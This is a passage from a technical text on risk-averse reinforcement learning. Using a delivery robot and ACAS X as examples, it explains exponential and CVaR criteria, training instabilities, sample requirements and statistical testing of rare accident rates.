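Aviation engineers have chosen parameters by their outcomes on a much larger problem. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped develop for the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers modelled an encounter between aircraft as an MDP. They set a large penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and smaller penalties for alerting the pilots and for reversing an earlier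 instruction. They then used dynamic programming to find the actions with the lowest expected penalty, and stored them in a table for use in flight.

It is hard to say in advance how many unnecessary alerts are as bad as one near-collision. The designers tried a set of costs, computed the table and ran it through many simulated encounters. They then looked at the collision risk and alert rate, adjusted the costs and repeated the process. The final costs are therefore settings that produced acceptable behaviour, not measurements of harm. Knox and colleagues advise against mixing cost and caution in a reward this way. The simulated collision risk and alert rate partly make up for this, because anyone can use them to judge the system without knowing the costs.

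ACAS X minimises an average cost, so the costs assigned to different outcomes determine how much risk it takes, as ρ does in the exponential criterion. The designers also had to adjust several costs at once. A search over one parameter can find every policy that is best for some value of that parameter, but trial and error over several parameters may miss a good combination.

### Whether a menu settles anything

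A critic could reply that computing the menu does not determine which row of the table is right. The operator still has to weigh return against accidents, just as they would have in choosing ρ.

That is true, but evidence can help to answer the question the operator now faces. Choosing Slow over Middle makes sense if preventing one more accident is worth £14,510. The earlier estimate, based on HSE's value for a death, puts the expected harm at £16,500 per accident, so Slow is worth its cost. No comparable evidence bears directly on whether ρ should be 90 or 100. The table also shows which disagreements about ρ don't affect the choice of policy. For example, a manager who favours a ρ of 120 and one who favours a ρ of 300 would both choose Middle.

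A stronger objection is that whoever draws up the menu can influence the choice. A table with only the mean return and the CVaR at 50 per cent would rank Fast first in both columns and leave out accidents. The people the robot may hit would probably choose different columns than its owner would. They should have a say in the columns as well as in the final choice, since they can't object to a harm that the table omits.

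Seeing the results before setting a standard can also lead an operator to choose a weaker one. An operator who learns that Fast earns 54,900 more than Middle over 10,000 deliveries may start to justify 100 accidents. It is safer to set the threshold T and the highest acceptable failure probability δ before anyone computes the front. If the operator has already set δ at 0.1 per cent, that limit excludes Fast, and the operator needs the table only to choose between Middle and Slow.

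## Training a risk-averse agent from data

Computing the optimality front requires the probability of every outcome. An operator who doesn't know these probabilities has to train the agent on trial episodes, usually in a simulator. The amount of data limits how cautious the agent can usefully be, because an agent cannot learn to avoid an accident that never occurs in training.

### How much data a low risk tolerance needs

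At ρ = 100, the exponential criterion penalizes an accident 148 times as heavily as an ordinary Fast delivery, so accidents contribute as much to the average penalty as all other deliveries combined if they happen about once in 148 deliveries. At ρ = 50, they contribute that much even if they happen only once in 22,000. A thousand trial deliveries are therefore too few to train an agent with ρ = 50, because they can't show whether accidents are that rare.

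More generally, a loss of size $L$ matters at a probability of about $e^{-L/\rho}$, and $N$ episodes reveal little about probabilities below $1/N$. A rough lower limit for a usable risk tolerance is therefore

$$\rho \approx \frac{L}{\log N}$$

For the robot, with $L$ = 500, the limit is about 72 with 1,000 deliveries, 54 with 10,000 and 36 with a million, so a thousand times as much data only halves it.

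Luck still matters above this limit. Suppose an agent with ρ = 100 tries each policy on 1,000 deliveries. It estimates Middle's certainty equivalent at 90 if it sees no accidents, 77.5 if it sees one and 66 if it sees two. Slow's certainty equivalent is 75, so the agent wrongly prefers Slow whenever Middle has two or more accidents, which happens in about 26 per cent of trials.

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*, proved that learning with this criterion can be exponentially expensive. They measured the cost by regret, which adds up, over all training episodes, how far the certainty equivalent of the agent's policy falls short of the best possible one. With rewards between 0 and 1, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ steps in total, the worst-case regret of any algorithm grows at least in proportion to

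$$\frac{e^{|\beta|H/2}-1}{|\beta|}\sqrt{T\log T}$$

The product |β|H is the largest possible return divided by ρ, so the regret grows exponentially as ρ shrinks relative to the range of returns. This is a worst case over all problems of a given size. The robot's problem is easier because every delivery in a day provides evidence about the same three accident rates.

Fei and colleagues also gave two algorithms whose regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, is at most proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ times a factor that contains $e^{3|\beta|H^2}$. They call these algorithms nearly optimal, but the upper bound is far above the lower bound. For |β| = 0.1 and 30 steps, the factor that depends on β is about 35 in the lower bound and about 10¹¹⁵ in the upper bound. Fei and three co-authors improved the upper bounds in 2021.

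Both algorithms explore by treating rarely tried actions as better than the data suggest. This bonus grows exponentially with |β|H, so an agent needs more optimism while learning if its final policy should be more cautious. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) applies the same principle to CVaR by shifting probability from the lowest predicted returns to the highest. Its agent found good policies substantially faster than existing methods in several simulated problems. Exploring this way can cause many accidents, which is a good reason to train the agent in a simulator.

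For processes that never end, Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026) show in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* that the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε², with constants that depend on the problem. Their theorem assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy, so it does not cover a robot that a crash can permanently disable.

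### Why exponentials make training unstable

An agent cannot learn the certainty equivalent by averaging single outcomes. If it converts each delivery's penalty back into a return before averaging, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and Fast scores its plain mean of 95 instead of 9.4. The agent has to average the exponentials first and take the logarithm afterwards. Many algorithms therefore learn

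$$Z(s,a) = E\big[e^{\beta R} \mid s, a\big]$$

where $R$ is the return from state $s$ onwards after action $a$.

These values quickly become too large or too small for the single-precision numbers that neural networks commonly use, which cannot exceed about $e^{88}$. With a reward of −1 per step and ρ = 0.1, each step multiplies the penalty by $e^{10}$, so the penalty passes that limit after nine steps. A day of 50 Fast deliveries without an accident has a penalty of $e^{-100}$ at ρ = 50, which is too small to store accurately.

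Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that improves its score, have a related problem. In the simplest version for the exponential criterion, each episode is weighted in proportion to $e^{-R/\rho}$. Suppose the robot trains on 400 days of 50 Fast deliveries each at ρ = 100, and one day has four accidents, which happens in about half of such batches. That day receives about 97 per cent of the total weight, so the other 399 days hardly affect the update.

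Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, address both problems. In an actor-critic method, one network (the critic) estimates how good each action is, and another (the actor) learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Their critic outputs the logarithm of Z. If its prediction is $x$ and the logarithm of the training target is $y$, the gradient of the squared error contains

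$$e^x(e^x - e^y) = e^{x+\max(x,y)}\, f(x,y)$$

where $f$ is always between −1 and 1. Only the exponential in front can overflow. The algorithm controls it by subtracting a constant from the exponent for each small batch of data and clipping the result. The actor's update uses the critic's logarithmic output, so it involves no exponential weights.

Subtracting a constant from every exponent preserves the relative weights of the outcomes, but clipping reduces the largest weights. Those large weights make an agent with a low ρ cautious, so an agent trained with heavy clipping may be less cautious than its ρ implies.

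Granados and Pacheco first compared the two kinds of critic on the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The logarithmic critic led to an optimal policy at all four settings, while the critic that learned Z directly did so at only one.

They then trained an agent that stored Z in a table on a 10 × 10 grid with a cliff, where each move gave a reward of −1 and a fall gave −10. At β = −1 the agent took a longer path away from the cliff, and at β = 1, which makes an agent seek risk, it walked along the edge. At β = −10 the values exploded and the agent could not reach the goal. A user who saw only that it stayed away from the cliff might mistake this failure for extreme caution.

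The main test used three simulated robots: a swimmer, a running cheetah and a four-legged ant. Each could earn reward by moving in either direction, but one direction led to a region where the reward became very noisy. The noise averaged zero, so an agent that ignored risk had no reason to avoid the region. Over ten training runs per task, the new method learned to avoid it and earned average returns similar to those of other risk-averse methods. It did better on every task than an earlier exponential actor-critic by Noorani, Mavridis and Baras.

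This is good evidence that the method trains stably, but weaker evidence that it prevents rare accidents. The noise affected every step in the region, so the agents had plenty of data about it, whereas the robot on Middle has only one accident in a thousand deliveries. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their method may not stabilise training in every setting, and that users have to tune β for each task.

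### Two values of a parameter on a cliff

Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a parameter θ, which corresponds to 1/ρ, on a 4 × 12 cliff grid. The penalty was 1 for each step and 30 for a fall. The agent had a 2 per cent chance of slipping at each step in the row beside the cliff, 80 per cent in the next row and none in the top row. They trained each agent ten times, for 500 episodes each time.

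At θ = 0.0001, the agent took the short route beside the cliff, much like an agent that ignored risk. At θ = 10, it favoured safer routes. Naskar and colleagues conclude that the policies become more risk-averse as θ increases. They tested only these two values, which differ by a factor of 100,000, so the experiment does not show where between them the behaviour changes.

If every slip beside the cliff led to a fall, each step there would carry a 2 per cent chance of losing 30. The table gives the sure loss that is as bad as this risk under the exponential criterion, ignoring discounting.

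| θ | ρ | Equivalent sure loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 26.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 29.6 |

Almost all of the change occurs between 0.01 and 1, where ρ is of the same order of magnitude as the loss from a fall. A designer tuning θ should therefore start with 1 divided by the largest plausible loss, then try larger and smaller values.

Even with similar rewards, the same risk parameter can produce different behaviour under different algorithms. A θ of 10 corresponds to β = −10, the value at which Granados and Pacheco's agent never reached its goal. Naskar and colleagues also use a different criterion, proposed by Porteus in 1975, which keeps θ fixed at every step. Under the exponential utility of a discounted return, the effective parameter shrinks from step to step. The two criteria can rank policies differently, so the θ in this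 experiment does not describe an attitude to risk in the discounted return as a whole.

Naskar and colleagues prove that after $n$ updates the error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof relies on exact updates shrinking the error by a constant factor. By their formula, that factor differs from 1 by only about $e^{-6000}$ on this grid at θ = 10. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of the training time at that setting, although the agents learned safer routes in 500 episodes.

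### Learning from the worst episodes

CVaR avoids exponentials, and its policy gradient follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which maximises τ minus 1/α times the average shortfall below τ. The best τ is the VaR, written here as $q$. At a maximum, a small change in τ has no first-order effect, so we can hold τ at $q$ while changing the policy. The policy then affects only how likely each episode is. The gradient of an average is the average of each episode's value multiplied by the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. The environment's own probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters, so only the action probabilities $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ remain:

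$$\nabla \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, E\Big[\mathbf{1}_{R \le q}\,(R - q) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{R \le q}$ is 1 for episodes with returns at or below $q$ and 0 for the rest. In a batch of 400 episodes, only about 20 contribute at α = 5 per cent, and only about four at 1 per cent. In these episodes the factor $R - q$ is never positive, so the method makes the actions in bad episodes less likely but never directly reinforces the actions in good ones.

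The number of useful episodes can even be zero. If the robot uses Middle for 400 deliveries, it has a 67 per cent chance of having no accident. In that case every return is 90, so $R - q$ is zero in every episode and the agent learns nothing from the batch.

### How training can ignore success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call one consequence "blindness to success". In their Guarded Maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long route avoids the guard and has the best CVaR.

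A standard CVaR agent failed to learn the long route. At one stage of training, about 90 per cent of its episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard and had the same low return. At α = 5 per cent, the agent learned only from these failures, because episodes that reached the goal safely had returns too high to be included in the calculation.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst returns are all identical is very unlikely to recover. If the worst 25 per cent of a policy's returns are identical, α is 5 per cent and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance that the agent recovers within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches reduce the chance further, because the agent recovers only if a batch contains unusually few bad episodes.

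The delivery robot shows that unlimited data may not help. Policy gradient methods train randomised policies, so the robot might use Slow on most deliveries and Middle on the rest. Its CVaR at 5 per cent is 75 if it never uses Middle and falls to about 66 as Middle's share rises to 95 per cent. It falls because the worst 5 per cent of deliveries includes all of Middle's accidents but none of its good deliveries. The CVaR starts to rise only when Middle's share exceeds 95 per cent, and it reaches 80.2 when the robot always uses Middle. An agent that starts mostly with Slow and improves its CVaR in small steps will therefore stay with Slow.

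Greenberg and colleagues address this problem by starting training at α = 1, where the agent learns from every episode, and gradually lowering α to its target. They also train more often in difficult conditions, such as on dangerous roads, and correct the weights so that the agent still optimises for the original conditions. This second technique requires control over the training conditions, which a simulator usually provides. With both techniques, the agent learned the long route in the maze and had better CVaR and mean returns than the standard method on all three test problems.

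Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that lowering α gradually can leave the agent stuck near the policy that ignores risk. This can happen to the robot. If it starts from Fast and uses Middle more often, its CVaR at 5 per cent drops from 0 to about −4.4 as Middle's share rises to 4 per cent, then climbs towards 80.2. The robot may never switch to Middle unless it already uses it on more than 4 per cent of deliveries when α reaches its target.

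### Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

Mead and colleagues propose keeping every episode but cutting off returns above a cap $C$. The agent then maximises

$$E\big[\min(R, C)\big]$$

They prove that if $C$ equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises this average also has the best CVaR. This is because the policy with the best CVaR has the highest possible average over its worst fraction α and averages $C$ over the rest, which is the most any policy can achieve there.

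At α = 5 per cent, the right cap for the robot is 90, the VaR of Middle. With this cap, the average rises steadily as the robot replaces Slow or Fast with Middle, so the robot does not get stuck at either policy. But nobody knows the right cap in advance, and other caps give different results.

| Cap | Fast | Middle | Slow | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 70.3 | 74.5 | 75 | Slow |
| 90 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 75 | Middle |
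| 100 | 95 | 89.5 | 75 | Fast |

Mead and colleagues estimate the cap during training by moving it a small step towards the current policy's VaR after each update. In the table, each cap equals the VaR of the policy it selects. The procedure could therefore settle on any of the three policies, depending on the starting cap. Any cap between about 75.5 and 94.5 selects Middle.

They also set a minimum cap slightly above the CVaR of an overly cautious policy that does nothing. For the robot, Slow is the equivalent policy, and a minimum of 76 would be enough to start it moving towards Middle. Too high a minimum would make the agent take more risk than α implies.

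Mead and colleagues tested capping on a betting game in which the player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with a 0.8 probability of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest mean, about 268 tokens, but loses everything in 74 per cent of games. Their goal was the best CVaR at 20 per cent, which requires smaller bets. They report that capping consistently outperformed the other methods in this game, a driving problem and versions of the Guarded Maze. They compared the methods by total steps taken in the environment, the right comparison for a method meant to waste less data.

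### Choosing actions from learned distributions

Distributional methods learn the whole range of possible returns. A quantile network receives a state, an action and a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and predicts the return at that quantile. During training, the prediction moves up with weight $u$ when the observed return is higher, and down with weight $1 - u$ when it is lower. These movements balance when a fraction $u$ of returns lies below the prediction.

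The agent can estimate an action's CVaR at 5 per cent by averaging the predictions for values of $u$ between 0 and 0.05. It then chooses the action with the highest CVaR. This takes only a small change to a standard algorithm. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes such methods as optimising static risk. However, according to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that the resulting policy may not be optimal for either the static or the nested criterion.

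Suppose a robot returns 100 on nine days in ten and breaks down on the tenth. After a breakdown, it can accept 0 or take an even chance of 30 or −20. If the agent considers only this choice, the gamble's CVaR at α = 10 per cent is −20, so it accepts 0. But the breakdowns are exactly the worst 10 per cent of days, so the CVaR of the whole return is the average over them, which the gamble would raise from 0 to 5.

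The agent's choices can conflict with the nested criterion, as in the earlier example of two coin tosses that pay 100 unless both come up tails. At α = 50 per cent, the tosses have a CVaR of 50, so the agent prefers them to a sure 25. Under the nested criterion they score 0, so the sure 25 is better. In a problem that contained both kinds of choice, the agent's policy would be optimal for neither criterion. This follows from the theorem that step-by-step optimisation works in general only for the exponential family, so a more accurate network would not prevent it.

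Lim and Malik proposed a correction in which the agent carries a threshold through the episode and adjusts it as rewards arrive. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that they did not prove the method converges, and that errors in the learned distribution also distort the threshold. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) adds that their analysis covers only problems where the best policy does not need to remember past rewards. Mead and colleagues cite later experiments in which the correction performed poorly compared with policy gradient methods.

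Théate and Ernst acknowledge a similar gap in their method. They want to maximise the average return while keeping the probability of a return below a threshold T under a limit δ. Their method chooses actions by a weighted sum of mean and tail, which they say is not exactly equivalent to that goal. It does not take T or δ as inputs, so the user has to find a suitable weight and tail fraction by trial and error.

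### Changing the parameter along the way

When α changes only during training, as in Greenberg and colleagues' method, its final value still defines the goal and the standard for judging the policy. The earlier values can affect which policy the agent learns.

An agent's risk parameter can also change while the agent is in use. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) trained an agent to choose repeatedly between two states, called the red and blue worlds, and moved its CVaR level from near 1 to near 0 as it ran. Across 50 runs, the agent first learned to stay in the blue world, which was better on average, and then switched to the red one, whose worst outcomes were less bad. The CVaR in this experiment is that of the reward at a single step, so setting its level does not directly set the risk in the total reward over a day or a year.

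Rojas and Lee argue that an agent that never stops learning needs such a measure. They say a static criterion requires either unlimited memory or a fixed end date, and a time-consistent nested criterion prevents new observations from changing the agent's view of what is risky. Their objection to nested criteria seems too strong. Time consistency only rules out a change of ranking that the agent knew beforehand would happen whatever it observed, so an agent that learns of ice on the road can still change its mind about the fast route.

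When α varies in use, no single value describes the agent's caution over a year. For example, the robot might make half its deliveries at α = 50 per cent, using Fast, and half at 5 per cent, using Middle. Its overall accident rate would be 0.55 per cent, which the operator could still compare with a limit.

The rule that changes the parameter therefore needs as much scrutiny as the parameter. A rule that relaxes caution after a run of good returns would be dangerous, because Fast has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 deliveries without an accident. An operator can limit the damage by letting the rule choose only policies that meet the cap on failures.

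### Signs that training has failed

An agent that does nothing may have learned that every action is too risky, or it may have stopped learning. Mead and colleagues suggest that any problem worth solving with a risk-averse agent should have a policy that beats doing nothing. If a simple hand-written policy scores better than the trained agent on the agent's own criterion, training has failed.

Results that vary widely between training runs are another warning. Designers usually repeat training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. In Naskar and colleagues' experiment, two algorithms for the same criterion both learned safer routes at θ = 10, but one algorithm's results varied more between seeds. An average over seeds can hide this variation. If three of four runs produce Middle and the fourth produces Slow, the average accident rate matches neither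 policy's rate, and the operator will deploy only one of them.

A policy that stays the same when the parameter changes is harder to interpret. The robot should choose Middle at any ρ from 95 to 345, so identical policies at 120 and 300 are correct. But clipped exponents, a batch of identical returns or a cap that stopped moving could also keep the policy from changing. Trying extreme values helps, because a very large ρ should reproduce the policy that maximises the average.

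A more thorough check is to train agents at several values of ρ and score every policy at every value. Each policy should score at least as well as the others at the ρ used to train it. Suppose training at ρ = 1,000 produces Fast and training at ρ = 200 produces Slow. At ρ = 200, Fast scores 78.8 and Slow scores 75, which shows that the second run failed, even though neither run found Middle. The check cannot detect a good policy that every run missed, and it needs enough test episodes to measure the scores reliably.

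## Testing the chosen policy, and harms the return does not record

Before relying on the chosen policy, the operator has to check on new episodes that it meets the limit δ on the probability of failure. The policy that did best in training probably had some luck there, so its training record makes it look safer than it is.

### How many accident-free trips are enough

If each trip independently has probability $p$ of an accident, the chance of completing $n$ trips without one is $(1-p)^n$. For Fast, the chance over 100 trips is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. An operator who accepts any policy that completes 100 trips without an accident would therefore accept Fast about 37 per cent of the time, although its accident rate of 1 per cent is ten times the limit of 0.1 per cent.

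A useful test is one that policies above the limit rarely pass. The usual standard is a 5 per cent chance of passing, which statisticians call 95 per cent confidence. A policy exactly at the limit passes with probability $0.999^n$, so the operator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.999} = 2{,}994.2$$

which means 2,995 trips without an accident. For quick estimates there is the rule of three, which O'Reilly's *Case Summary* gives for samples with no failures: after n trials, the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 3/n. A hundred accident-free trips therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 per cent.

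Middle's accident rate is exactly 0.1 per cent, so it fails this test 95 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a policy needs a rate of about 0.0035 per cent. A test can only confirm a limit that is well above the policy's true rate. HSE's limit for the public implies a limit of 0.5 per cent. If the operator uses that figure, Middle has a reasonable chance of passing, and a longer test that allows a few accidents improves that chance.

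| Accidents allowed | Trips needed to show a rate of at most 0.5% | Chance that Middle passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | about 950 | 75% |
| 3 | about 1,550 | 93% |

The operator has to fix the number of allowed accidents before the test. Suppose the operator plans 2,995 trips with no accidents allowed but, after one accident, extends the test to about 4,740 trips, the right length for a test that allows one. A policy at the 0.1 per cent limit then has a 7.6 per cent overall chance of passing instead of 5. Testing many policies causes a similar problem. If 20 policies are at the limit, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes.

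Trials alone are impractical for testing very rare harms. RAND, an American research organisation, asked how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are safe. By 2015, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, but that was too few miles to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that they match that rate.

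### When trips are not independent

O'Reilly notes that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Real trips often violate both conditions. Suppose one day in 20 is icy, accidents happen only on icy days, and 2 per cent of trips on those days end in an accident. The overall rate is again 0.1 per cent. If the operator runs 100 trips a day for 30 days, this policy passes the test about 26 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, mostly because many months have no icy days.

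Running trips on more days would help much more than running more trips per day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2023) also treats the dependence between tests as uncertain. The assessor states how confident they are that failures tend to follow one another, and the calculation uses both the total number of failures and the number that came directly after another failure.

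The test conditions must also match real use. Three thousand summer trips don't show how the policy performs on ice, whatever the calculated confidence level.

### Why tail measures are hard to estimate

An operator who chose the policy by CVaR or the exponential criterion may also want to test the policy's score on that criterion. The obvious way to estimate the score is to apply the criterion to the observed returns as if they were the whole distribution. With 1,000 Middle trips, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many accidents happen to occur.

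| Criterion | No accident (37% of tests) | One accident (37%) | Two accidents (18%) | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 5% | 90 | 80.2 | 70.4 | 80.2 |
| CVaR at 1% | 90 | 41 | −8 | 41 |
| Exponential, ρ = 100 | 90 | 77.5 | 66.4 | 78.1 |
| Exponential, ρ = 50 | 90 | −57 | −91 | −14 |

One accident in 1,000 trips is Middle's true rate, so that column has the true scores. CVaR at 5 per cent averages the worst 50 of the 1,000 trips, so an extra accident lowers it by 490/50, or 9.8. CVaR at 1 per cent averages only ten trips, so an extra accident lowers it by 49. In general, the typical error for Middle is about

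$$\frac{490}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}$$

Reducing α from 5 to 1 per cent therefore takes 25 times as many trips for the same accuracy. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) has the same factor of 1/α in its error terms, written as 1/(1 − α) because it measures α from the other end of the distribution. As α shrinks, the error grows more slowly if returns vary smoothly, because the outcomes within a smaller tail are then more alike.

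*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) bounds the error in estimated VaR for any distribution, but bounds the error in estimated CVaR only when the tail is not heavy. With a heavy tail, an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could be bad enough to change the true CVaR drastically.

Better statistical methods can reduce the data needed to estimate risk only so far. *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* (2023) proves that the number of samples needed to estimate a risk measure grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Longer episodes can require more data too. In *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), the upper bound on the number of samples needed to evaluate a fixed policy grows with the fourth power of the number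 of steps when states are continuous.

The last column of the table shows another problem with the exponential criterion. At ρ = 50, the estimates average −14, well above the true score of −57. Taking the logarithm of an average makes the estimate too optimistic, and the gap widens as ρ falls because more of the true score comes from outcomes the sample may not contain.

Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, illustrate this with an insurer that sets its premium by the exponential criterion. They drew losses from a known distribution with a mean of 2.4. At the highest risk aversion they tried, the right premium is about 3.3. Even with 500 observed losses, the more risk-averse insurers set their premiums significantly too low.

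Statisticians often estimate such a bias by bootstrapping: drawing new samples from the observed data and recalculating the estimate each time. Sadana and colleagues found that this still understates the risk, because resampling cannot produce extreme losses that were never in the data. Their method fits a smooth distribution with a component for the tail, then draws new samples from it to measure the bias. The correction depends on the fitted tail having roughly the right shape, which 1,000 trips without an accident could not establish.

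The robot's case has a simpler solution because the operator knows how much an accident lowers the return, so only the probability of an accident is uncertain. After 1,000 trips without an accident, the upper limit on that probability is about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Putting this limit into the formulas gives, with the same confidence, a CVaR at 5 per cent of at least 61 and a certainty equivalent at ρ = 50 of at least −110, so reporting 90 for either would be misleading.

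### Making failures more common in the test

Most trips in a random test are uneventful and add little information. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for the change. If an outcome ω has probability P(ω) in reality and Q(ω) in the test, each failure counts with weight P(ω)/Q(ω):

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\omega_i)}{Q(\omega_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{trip } i \text{ fails}\}$$

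Suppose a simulator can raise Middle's accident rate from 0.1 to 10 per cent. To correct for the increase, each simulated accident counts as a hundredth of an accident. A thousand simulated trips produce about 100 accidents, and the estimate of the original rate is typically off by 9.5 per cent of that rate. Ordinary trials would need about 111,000 trips for the same accuracy.

The saving depends on new assumptions. The engineer has to know the real probabilities, because if ice is twice as common as the weights imply, the estimated rate of accidents on ice will be half the true one. The test also has to cover every way the robot can fail. If the simulator adds ice but the robot also crashes in fog, accidents in fog remain as rare in the test as before, or become rarer.

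Engineers can look for faults by having an optimisation program search the simulator for combinations of weather, traffic and sensor errors that cause a crash. This is a good way to reject a policy, because it can find a failure that random trials would miss for years. It is a poor way to approve one, because the search does not give the probability of the failures it finds, and finding none does not bound the accident rate unless the search covered all the possibilities.

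### Extrapolating from moderately bad outcomes

Extreme value theory estimates outcomes that are rarer than anything in the data. Its central result for this purpose, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, concerns the amount by which a loss X exceeds a high threshold u. For a wide class of distributions, this excess approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(X - u > x \mid X > u) \approx \Big(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

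Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches 0, the right-hand side becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 deliveries are more than 20 minutes late, and the operator wants to estimate the chance of a delay above 45 minutes, which has never happened. With σ = 5, the formula gives 0.03 per cent if ξ is 0 and 0.24 per cent if ξ is 0.3. Fifty observations cannot reliably distinguish these two values of ξ, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of seven. A lower threshold would provide more data, but the theorem's approximation is less accurate there.

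The method also assumes that extreme outcomes arise in the same way as moderate ones. Crashes arise differently from delays, so fitting the delays gives no estimate of the crash rate. If collisions develop in the same way as near misses, the operator could instead record how close the robot comes to pedestrians and extrapolate to a distance of zero. Sadana and colleagues say the method is commonly used to estimate CVaR, but that such methods do not directly apply to the exponential criterion.

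*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used the theory to train agents. Their agent learned the distribution of future returns but replaced the part beyond a chosen quantile with a generalised Pareto distribution. They tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a speed limit of 2.5. Each step above the limit had a 5 per cent chance of a penalty of 50, and the failure rate was the percentage of such steps.

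The agents failed on 35.17 per cent of steps with the threshold at the 0.90 quantile and on 2.87 per cent with it at 0.96. Somavaji NS and colleagues attribute the difference to the closer fit further into the tail. That is plausible, but they compared only two thresholds on a handful of trained agents, and the results at 0.90 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. A rarer penalty was also harder to learn from. When its probability fell from 10 to 3 per cent, the failure rate at the 0.96 threshold rose from 1.07 to 6.43 per cent.

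The agents that failed on 35 per cent of steps had a higher CVaR (184) than those that failed on 3 per cent (157). This CVaR is calculated from the agents' own learned distributions, so it may be a poor guide to the returns they would actually get. Somavaji NS and colleagues also compared predicted and observed return distributions on HalfCheetah. The average gap was about 15 for their agent and between 38 and 58 for three agents without the fitted tail. The same comparison is worth making when testing any policy.

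### Using records from an earlier policy

An operator with an existing fleet may have years of records and want to judge a new policy before any robot uses it. Importance weights can help here too. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and an episode from the old policy μ gets the weight

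$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where π is the new policy. To estimate the new policy's failure probability, the operator adds up the weights of the episodes with returns at or below T and divides the sum by n, the total number of episodes:

$$\hat P(R \le T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \mathbf{1}\{R_i \le T\}$$

Repeating this for every T gives the whole distribution, from which the operator can calculate VaR, CVaR or the certainty equivalent.

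Long episodes leave very little usable data. Suppose the new policy is deterministic, and the old one chose the same action with probability 0.8 at each step. About 11 per cent of ten-step episodes match the new policy throughout, but only one 50-step episode in 70,000 does. The rest have zero weight. A tail estimate then depends on the few matching episodes that also went badly, and there may be none.

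The old policy must also have taken every action the new one would, and the records must include whatever influenced the old policy's choices. If human dispatchers used Fast only on quiet streets and did not record the traffic, Fast will look safer than it is. Estimates from records can show that a new policy is dangerous, but a low estimated accident rate still needs confirmation in supervised trials.

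### Risk aversion is not robustness

A policy may do well in every test and then fail because real conditions differ from the model. Risk aversion within the model protects against such an error only if the error raises the probability of outcomes that the criterion already weights heavily. At ρ = 200, for example, the agent uses Middle, and would still be right to do so if Middle's accident rate were 0.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. But the model does not include theft. If thieves started taking parcels from slow robots, a more cautious agent, with a lower ρ, would switch to Slow and have more parcels stolen.

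Noorani and colleagues give a guarantee for errors of limited size. If the real distribution is within relative entropy ε of the model, and no return exceeds $R_{\max}$, then

$$P(R \le T) \le \frac{R_{\max} - \mathrm{CE}_\rho + \rho\varepsilon}{R_{\max} - T}$$

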